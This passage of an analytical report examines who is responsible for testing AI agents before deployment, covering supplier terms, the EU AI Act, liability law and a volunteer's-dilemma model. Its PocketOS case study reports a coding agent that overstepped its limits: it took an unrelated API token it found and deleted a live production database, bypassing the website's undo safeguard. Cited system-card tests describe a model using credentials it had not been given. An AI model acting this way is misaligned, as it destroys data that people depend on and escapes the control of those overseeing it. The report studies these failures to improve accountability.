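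| Can permitted tools combine to cause harm? | Probably the application developer, for attacks only | Invoice company | "Organisations", by testing the entire workflow |
| Does the agent handle the eight awkward invoices correctly? | No row | Not covered | "Organisations", as part of task accuracy and edge cases |

Together, the three documents assign suppliers a fair amount of security testing, but none makes a supplier responsible for confirming that the agent pays this company's invoices correctly.

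### What the suppliers' terms promise

IMDA advises deployers to set out the division of testing in their contracts, including any performance guarantees, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. Suppliers' standard terms leave a large gap.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and Claude. Two researchers independently coded each document's terms on ownership, liability, data use and delegated action. The documents consistently give users rights over the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. For instance, OpenAI's terms of use give users ownership of the output and require them to evaluate whether it is accurate and suits their purpose.

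The tools differ more in who pays when a third party makes a claim. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require the user to indemnify them against certain claims, which means covering their losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Treude argues that such terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, regardless of how much the agent decided for itself. That was reasonable when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggested line.

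The sample is small, covers only coding tools, and mixes consumer terms with business ones. The invoice company would sign business terms, which are more favorable to the customer in some respects but similar on testing.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to evaluate whether outputs are appropriate for their use case, including whether a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or that the service is fit for a particular purpose. Validation is meant to establish almost exactly that fitness, so the terms leave that part of the testing to the customer. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and generally cap each party's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

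The indemnity that Anthropic and OpenAI give business customers covers claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. An invoice agent is far more likely to pay the wrong supplier than to infringe a copyright. The protection also has exclusions that matter for an agent built from several companies' products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with other technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude claims where the customer combined the output with products OpenAI didn't provide, or ignored relevant safety features.

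Under the agent section of the same OpenAI terms (version of 13 November 2026), customers decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and are responsible for what it does. They must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing actions. They are also responsible for the agent's transactions, and must monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a log of changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026, so a company that signed up that summer may have acquired them without renegotiating.

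If the invoice company buys from a vendor, it may never deal with the model developer directly, but the developer's terms can still bind it. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the vendor's customer to Anthropic's commercial terms and have the customer acknowledge that it should not rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. Three agreements don't establish how common the practice is, but they show that a duty to check can pass from the developer through the vendor to the deployer without anyone along the way running a test.

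### Whether the buyer can do the testing

Suppliers have a reasonable case for these terms. The customer chooses the task, the instructions and the payment limit, and the supplier sees none of the customer's unwritten rules. The possible losses are also large relative to the agent's price. Suppose a customer processes 100,000 invoices a year, averaging €2,000 each, and pays €50,000 a year for the agent. If the agent paid one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, it would misdirect €200,000 a year, four times its price, though the customer would probably recover some of it. A supplier that guaranteed every payment would have to charge for that risk, as an insurer does.

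Treude objects that the terms assume users can validate what the tool produces, which becomes harder as the tool does more by itself. A clerk can check one proposed payment, but it is much harder to check 400 completed ones, each with a chain of searches and decisions behind it. IMDA adds that deployers may struggle to see what a third party's agent bases its conclusions on, and it treats limited visibility into a vendor's product as a reason to rate a deployment as riskier.

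The objection is only partly right about an invoice agent. The company can use its own invoices and clerks to test whether the agent pays correctly, without access to the model's internals. It does need the vendor's cooperation to run the agent without moving money, since it would otherwise have to test on live payments. It can't inspect how well the platform separates its data from other customers', and it may not be able to tell whether an error came from the model or the harness. Making the buyer responsible for the result is defensible if the supplier also provides the means of checking it, but the standard terms quoted here cover the buyer's responsibility in far more detail than the means of checking.

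IMDA suggests that buyers require disclosures about the agent's capabilities and ask for logs of its tool calls. If the vendor refuses, IMDA suggests looking for another product or narrowing the agent's job. Under CoSAI's plan, companies write a responsibility matrix into their vendor contracts. CoSAI states that its framework sets no penalties, so the contract must provide the remedy.

The invoice company could add one line to that matrix that makes the company accountable for the workflow test and requires the vendor to supply a test environment and complete logs. A large customer might also obtain a guarantee for something the vendor controls, such as the payment limit. It should check which document takes precedence, though, because OpenAI's service terms override the customer's main agreement where the two conflict.

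## What the law requires of each party

The law does little to change how contracts divide the testing of an agent that pays invoices. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that customers often bear the risk of whatever the agent does unless they negotiate hard. The EU's AI Act requires somebody to test an agent before anyone uses it, but only for a short list of sensitive uses. Product liability law, and most of the British and American law that applies to agents, instead makes somebody pay after an agent has done harm.

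### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore creates two regulated objects, the model and the finished system, each with its own set of rules.

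Under the Act, the model developer is a provider of a general-purpose model. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a company that builds its own invoice agent is a provider even if it never sells it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for professional purposes.

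The vendor of a finished agent is normally the system provider. The roles are less clear on a platform like HubSpot's, because the Act doesn't specify how much configuration amounts to development. Who counts as the provider would matter much more for an agent used in hiring than it does for an invoice agent.

A customer can also become a model provider by retraining the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens roughly when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions and connecting a payment system fall far below that threshold.

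### What the model provider must pass on

Article 53 requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents, listed in an annex, include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data.

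That list does not include test results. The provider must record how it tested the model and what it found in separate documents, which it shows to regulators on request. The vendor has no clear right to see those results, though it could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some of them, and the leading developers publish system cards anyway. Article 53 gives the invoice company no rights unless it builds the agent itself.

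Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including by simulating attacks on them. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards that classification, and that the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models covers their use in agents. These duties still concern the model. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model. A vendor's statement that the model complies with the AI Act therefore does not answer a question about the agent.

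### The invoice agent under the Act

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. Paying a company's bills, for example, is not one of the listed areas.

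The company could still end up using the agent for something on the list. The list includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, so it might cover an agent that also decided which sole traders may buy on credit. It also includes monitoring and evaluating workers, which the company might be doing if it used the agent's records to rank its clerks.

Otherwise the AI Act requires very little. Its bans on harmful manipulation apply to every agent, and its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. If the agent emails a supplier's clerk about a rejected invoice, the provider must have designed it so that the clerk knows an AI is writing, unless that is obvious. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's main duties, covers only high-risk systems. So the Act does not require anyone to test whether the agent pays invoices correctly. That seems reasonable for a law about safety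 and fundamental rights, since a misdirected payment costs money that the company can often recover.

### The same agent screening job applicants

If the company also uses the agent to read applications and choose which ones a manager sees, this second task falls under the Act's high-risk list, which expressly includes analysing and filtering job applications. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people, and an agent that scores applicants on their work history would be profiling them.

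Whether the vendor or the company owes the provider's duties depends largely on how the vendor presents the agent. If the vendor's instructions or sales material present it as a recruitment tool, recruitment is part of its intended purpose. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the company is its deployer.

If the vendor sold the agent for other office work and the company uses it for recruitment, Article 25 makes the company the provider. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate with the company, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. These duties don't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could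 then have all the provider's duties and no right under this article to the vendor's help.

Many vendors advertise a vaguer purpose, such as an agent for any office task. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including in its advertising. A buyer could argue that "any office task" includes recruitment, and the vendor could answer that it never specified recruitment. A buyer would benefit from having the vendor confirm in writing whether the intended purpose includes recruitment before the agent handles any job applications.

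The provider, whichever company that is, must test the system before anyone uses it. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose, which is close to an acceptance test. The provider must also manage the quality of any data it uses for training and testing, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. After that, the system needs a conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body, and signs a declaration that the system complies. A company that redirected a general agent to hiring would therefore assess its own system.

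If the vendor is the provider, the company has the lighter duties in Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. These duties do not expressly include testing the agent before launch.

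| Question | Invoice agent | Same agent screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use on the high-risk list? | Normally not | Yes, under recruitment |
| Who is the system's provider? | Usually the vendor | The vendor if it offered the agent for recruitment; the company if it changed the purpose |
| Must anyone test it for this use beforehand? | No | The provider, against thresholds set in advance |
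| Must an outside body check it? | No | No |
| What does Article 26 require of the deployer? | Nothing | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants |
| When do the main duties start? | Transparency rules: 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules: 2 December 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in the summer of 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A company that starts screening applicants with an agent in December 2026 therefore has about a year before the rules apply, but it must already comply with discrimination and data protection law.

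There is little official guidance on agents. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported plans for guidelines on high-risk classification and responsibilities along the value chain. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's page on agents doesn't mention any of these guidelines or explain how far a customer may configure an agent before becoming its provider. The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage", though its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

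Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach suits agents. They argue that it assumes a system with fixed boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separate roles, and that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows. In their opening example, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine business. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is an anecdote, but it exposes a weakness in testing for an intended purpose, because the purpose was the same in both offices while the people dealing with the agent were different.

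### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, meaning that an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

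The directive also covers a chain of suppliers. Suppose a household agent deletes a family's photo archive because of a defect in the underlying model. The agent's manufacturer is liable for the defective agent, and the model developer may be liable as the maker of the defective component. If both are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the family can claim the whole amount from either company and leave the two to divide it between them. The model developer is not liable if the defect came from the agent's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. Someone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. None of these companies can exclude its liability to the family by contract.

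The directive doesn't cover either of the company's two uses, so it gives developers and vendors less reason to test the whole agent than it appears to. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes are excluded. A company that pays the same invoice twice can't claim because it isn't a natural person and its loss is purely financial. A rejected applicant is a natural person but can't claim for discrimination alone.

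For products that do fall under it, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which can include test records, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. Thorough testing is no general defence, because a company can be liable for a defective product however carefully it tested it.

### How British regulators apply existing law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators apply the laws they already have. On 30 October 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator, Ofcom, published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement sets out the regulators' current work, how they will cooperate, and how existing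 law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they published DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which tells ministers what the regulators expect from firms that bring such agents to market. Neither document is aimed at the invoice company, because an agent in an accounts department is not really a personal agent.

Earlier guidance from one of the four, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is more useful on testing. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. They should use test results to check the agent, and improve it if necessary, before they deploy it. A business may break the law if it doesn't check that its AI supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the AI, which in the CMA's usage includes testing. Fines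 can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

The CMA comes close here to saying that a deployer may not simply assume that its vendor has tested the agent. But the guidance covers only dealings with consumers, so it does not apply to the invoice company while its agent deals only with other businesses. It would apply if the agent decided on refunds for consumers, as in one of the CMA's examples. In that example, somebody with suitable experience regularly reviews whether the agent applies the law and the firm's own returns policy.

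An agent may also fall under several regulators at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of a March 2026 DRCF paper, notes that one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law. On claims between private parties, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, concluded in a July legal statement that English law can generally deal with harm from the use of AI (Freshfields, 2026). A claimant would therefore rely on existing rules such as negligence, which usually requires a company to take reasonable care but sets no fixed list of tests.

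### American law

The United States has no general federal statute that requires a company to test an AI agent before using it, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat careless deployment as an unfair practice. In 2023 it brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system falsely flagged customers and that Rite Aid had failed to test or even ask about its accuracy before deploying it. One vendor's contract had expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The case concerned harm to consumers, but the vendor's disclaimer, which closely resembles those in AI suppliers' terms, did not protect Rite Aid and arguably should have prompted it to test the system.

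Since 1 January 2026, a company in California that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the model developer, the vendor and the deployer. It doesn't make any of them automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, and can still argue that another party, including one of the other two companies, was at fault.

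*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be directly liable to the people its software screens. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. The employers had allegedly let the software reject or advance candidates, which is traditionally the employer's task. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

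Those rulings show that a vendor can't assume only its customer will be sued, though they did not decide whether the software discriminates. A term in Workday's contracts that makes the employer responsible for hiring decisions may settle what Workday and the employer owe each other afterwards, but applicants never agreed to it.

Some American hiring rules require or reward testing. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If a tool forwards 30 of every 100 male applicants and 20 of every 100 female applicants, women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the city sets no pass mark. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing,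 or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality of the testing, how recent it was and what the employer did about the results are also relevant. The regulations don't require an audit.

Banks have had the most developed duty to check other companies' models. Under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued in 2011, people independent of a model's development were supposed to validate it before use, even if the bank had bought it from a vendor. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, which they considered too new and fast-changing. The new guidance therefore doesn't cover the kind of model that the invoice agent uses, but under separate guidance from 2023, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to third parties.

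### Whether liability makes companies test

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows how a duty to compensate customers for a chatbot's errors can imply a duty to check its answers beforehand. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website to ask about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the discount within 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the same website that said the discount did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

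In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

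The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the view that liability leads companies to test their agents. A company that has to show it took reasonable care needs evidence, and records of a sensible trial are the obvious kind. The Rite Aid case and California's hiring regulations also fit this view. On this view, legislators needn't write a test for every workflow, which they would do badly. They can let each company work out what care requires, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will look for them before its customers find them.

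No airline would pay for a serious testing programme to avoid a C$650 claim, and most customers with a claim that small never bring it. Mass claims such as Mobley's give companies more reason to test, but they take years, and vendors keep selling in the meantime. Test records can also help the other side in court if they show a problem that the company found but failed to fix. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not test, though under rules like California's the lack of a test can also count against it.

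Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no company in the supply chain fully understands both the model's weaknesses and how it is used. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure commonly depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the company took. If the deployer could not have foreseen a failure, the threat of liability can't have prompted it to test for that failure. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user mainly responsible but also give suppliers duties based on their knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would probably add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

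That objection is stronger for faults hidden inside the model than for ordinary business mistakes. An experienced accounts clerk who knew nothing about the model could have predicted that a merged supplier might send the same bill twice, and the invoice company could have tested for it. But the double payment injured no consumer or job applicant, so hardly any of this law gave anyone outside the company a reason to ask whether it had done so. The company's main reason to test is that it will bear the loss, but that will prompt it to test only if it realises that nobody else has.

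## What happens when each party assumes another has tested

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, believed that others had made its agent safe. On 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the company's live database. PocketOS was the deployer. Anthropic had trained the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had supplied the harness. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the data. The agent was working on software rather than invoices, but the invoice company depends on much the same parties.

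### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the following day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

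To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using.

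The backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The loss turned out to be temporary. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway recovered the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, which PocketOS evidently didn't know about either.

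### What each company had checked

Anthropic had already seen the model use credentials it had not been given. The Opus 4.6 system card, published in February, describes an employee asking the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model had no login, so it searched, found a misplaced token that it recognized as somebody else's, and used it. In another case, it used a Slack token found on the computer it was running on.

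Anthropic had also tested for the other half of the accident, using more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, including some where a careless agent would wipe a data volume. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. In a separate test of operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take an obvious illicit shortcut, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login. But it worked around obstacles in other unapproved ways more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged this.

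The test most like the accident was published 17 days before it, in the card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave each model a half-finished task that was hard to complete without side effects, with little time and no person to ask. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time. A secondary summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, reports an 8.2% failure rate for Opus 4.6 in this test, but that figure also includes runs where the model gave up too easily, so it doesn't show how often the model destroyed something. A Cursor customer using Opus 4.6 had little reason to read the card for a different model. Another AI model simulated the tools in this test, so the test couldn't have revealed anything about Railway.

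Cursor's safeguards are harder to assess, because most of what is public about them in this case comes from an angry customer. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that guardrails can stop commands that would "alter or destroy production environments". The rules that the agent quoted back after the deletion included one against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, so a filter that looked only for git commands would not have stopped it.

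Railway's website had safeguards against accidental deletion. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, described a 48-hour period in which a customer could undo the deletion of a volume. Anyone deleting a volume also had to be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account had one. The agent bypassed these safeguards by using Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to Railway. Abdelwahab acknowledged after the incident that deletions made through the API took effect immediately and that customers could not undo them.

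When Crane alerted Cooper, Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Cooper didn't say which evals. Abdelwahab's post mentions continuous tests for the Railway Agent, the company's own assistant, which holds destructive operations for the user to review. If Cooper meant those tests, Railway had tested its own agent, but its customer was using someone else's.

PocketOS had taken the precautions it knew about. It used a staging environment, paid for Anthropic's flagship model and wrote explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. But Crane didn't know what the domain token could do, and he blames Railway for offering no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. But Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, whereas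 the tokens Abdelwahab lists mainly limit where a program can act. A token for one project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

PocketOS could have found this out in a few minutes by creating an empty volume in a spare project and trying to delete it with the domain token. Railway could have run the same test. Crane's account includes no mention of such a test or of a practice restore from a backup.

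| Company | What it said afterwards | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public statement in the press coverage | Whether it had tested Opus 4.6 with a stray token that could delete live data |
| Cursor | No public statement in the press coverage | Whether its guardrails were switched on, and whether it had tried them on requests to a cloud provider |
| Railway | Blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token and an old API route; extended the 48-hour undo to the API | Which evaluations Cooper meant, and whether any covered customers' agents using the API |
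| PocketOS | Blamed Cursor and Railway; said it would go on using AI | Whether it had ever checked the token's reach, and which actions it let the agent take without approval |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that Cursor and Anthropic had been silent. ABC News had asked both companies for comment.

The agent's own explanation may be accurate, but it isn't a log of what caused the deletion. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far.

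None of the four companies has described testing the whole sequence, in which an agent gets stuck in staging, finds a powerful token and uses it on an API that has no undo. Any one of several changes would have interrupted the sequence. The model could have stopped at the credential problem, Cursor's software could have blocked the request, Railway could have delayed the deletion, or PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere else. With so many possible safeguards, each company could easily think its own was not the one that mattered. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

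### The volunteer's dilemma

A standard model in game theory explains why parties may leave a worthwhile test undone even when they all want it done. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, considered a group in which any one member can secure a benefit for everyone by making a sacrifice. Each member wants the benefit but would rather someone else made the sacrifice.

Suppose each of N parties could run a test at cost c. If at least one does, the test reveals the fault in time. If none does, every party suffers the full loss L. The test is worth running because c is less than L. Each party decides without knowing what the others will do.

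A party that tests always pays c, while a party that skips the test loses L only if all the others skip it too. If each party independently skips the test with probability q, all N−1 others skip it with probability q^(N−1), and the expected loss from skipping is L × q^(N−1).

If that expected loss were greater than c, every party would test, and if it were less, none would. When all the parties behave alike, the only stable point is where the two are equal:

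c = L × q^(N−1), so q = (c/L)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that all N parties skip the test is q^N, or (c/L)^(N/(N−1)). If the test costs a quarter of the loss, c/L is 0.25, and the probability that nobody tests is 0.25^2, or 6.25%, with two parties and 0.25^1.5, or 12.5%, with three.

| Parties | Chance that each one tests | Chance that nobody tests | Chance that more than one tests |
|---|---|---|---|
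| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 37% | 15.7% | 47.2% |

A company on its own would always run this test. When other parties could also run it, the chance that no one does rises with the number of parties, approaching 25%. The parties also waste effort. With three of them, at least two run the test half the time, though one test would have been enough.

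*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. So the theory gives good reason to expect each party to hold back from testing, but it is a poor basis for expecting that a fourth supplier makes it more likely that nobody tests.

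### Where the dilemma misleads

The formula assumes that every party bears the whole loss, but suppliers' standard terms put most of it on the deployer. A vendor has no reason to run a test that costs more than the vendor expects to lose. This should help, because the deployer is then the only party with enough at stake, and a party in that position always tests.

But it does so only if it knows its position. Suppose the invoice company could run a €10,000 test for a fault that would cost it €40,000, and thinks there is a probability p that the vendor has already tested for the fault and fixed it. Testing is worthwhile if (1 − p) × €40,000 exceeds €10,000, so p must be below 75%. A finance director who is 80% sure that the vendor has dealt with the fault will therefore rationally skip the test, even if the vendor has never looked. Crane's belief in being protected would have had the same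 effect.

The parties in the formula also can't talk to each other, whereas the invoice company can ask its vendor whether it has tested the agent. The answer may not settle the matter, because the vendor could sincerely say yes but mean a different test. If someone had asked Railway in March whether it guarded against accidental deletion, it could truthfully have described the 48-hour undo.

No single party's test can cover the whole agent, so the assumption that any one test will do is the most misleading of all. It is true only of a few simple faults, such as the domain token's excessive powers, which either Railway or PocketOS could have discovered. Anthropic can test whether a model tends to use stray credentials, but not whether PocketOS has left any where the agent can find them. Railway can test its API without learning anything about Cursor's guardrails.

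When the tests differ, the parties need all of them. If three suppliers each run their own necessary test 90% of the time, independently, at least one test will be missing about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Even when all three tests are done, the parts may not have been tested together. The volunteer's dilemma explains why a party might leave a shared test to others, but it greatly understates how much can remain untested when every party runs its own test.

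### Whose job the engineers think it is

The dilemma also assumes that each party recognises the job as possibly its own and calculates whether to do it. Widder and Nafus (2023) found something rather different in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, for which they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about responsible AI guidelines. These guidelines typically ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm.

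The engineers often didn't think these questions were theirs to answer, or that they had the power or ability to answer them. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also encourages engineers to see the consequences as the responsibility of whoever comes before or after them in the chain.

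The interviews were about ethical duties, not acceptance tests, and 27 interviews can't establish how common the attitude is. But if engineers take the same attitude to testing, cheaper tests or larger losses won't help much. An engineer who thinks a test is another company's job isn't weighing its cost, so somebody has to assign the job.

Even a willing engineer may not be able to see enough of the supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit beyond which a company can't see who else is involved or what they do. PocketOS could see Cursor and Railway, but it couldn't see that the API lacked the protection the website had.

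Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, reported on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed agents. Like Gardhouse and colleagues, they argue that legal duties tied to fixed roles fit agents badly. They also say that, to be responsible in more than name, a supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. An agent can undermine each of these. For example, it may act faster than a person can review its actions, and another company may hold the logs.

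They propose testing the whole system before anyone approves it, by analysing how one failure could lead to another. This is expert opinion, and the workshop didn't measure how often companies do this. At the invoice company, the accounts clerk would meet almost none of the four conditions if the agent paid suppliers overnight and the vendor kept the logs.

### How many companies test before launch

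Surveys suggest that many companies do some testing, though none of those below directly measures whether companies test a general agent for a specific workflow. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That figure covers AI tools in general, and only their security.

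LangChain, which sells tools for building and evaluating agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Just over half said their organisations evaluated agents on prepared test sets. The respondents were mostly people interested in agents, so the share may well be lower among ordinary businesses.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. It found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents. The eight awkward invoices need this kind of human judgement. But reading an agent's output after launch also counts as human evaluation, so the 74% isn't a measure of testing before launch.

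None of these surveys distinguishes testing by the deployer from testing by its vendor, so a respondent could answer yes in good faith when only the vendor had run an evaluation. Published documents do not resolve this because most vendors in the AI Agent Index disclose little. There is no sound estimate of how many companies have tested an agent on their own workflow before launch.

### The Epic sepsis model

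Hospitals ran into a similar problem with older software. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. These hospitals had more reason to rely on their supplier than buyers of a general agent do, because the model had one purpose and Epic had tested it for that purpose.

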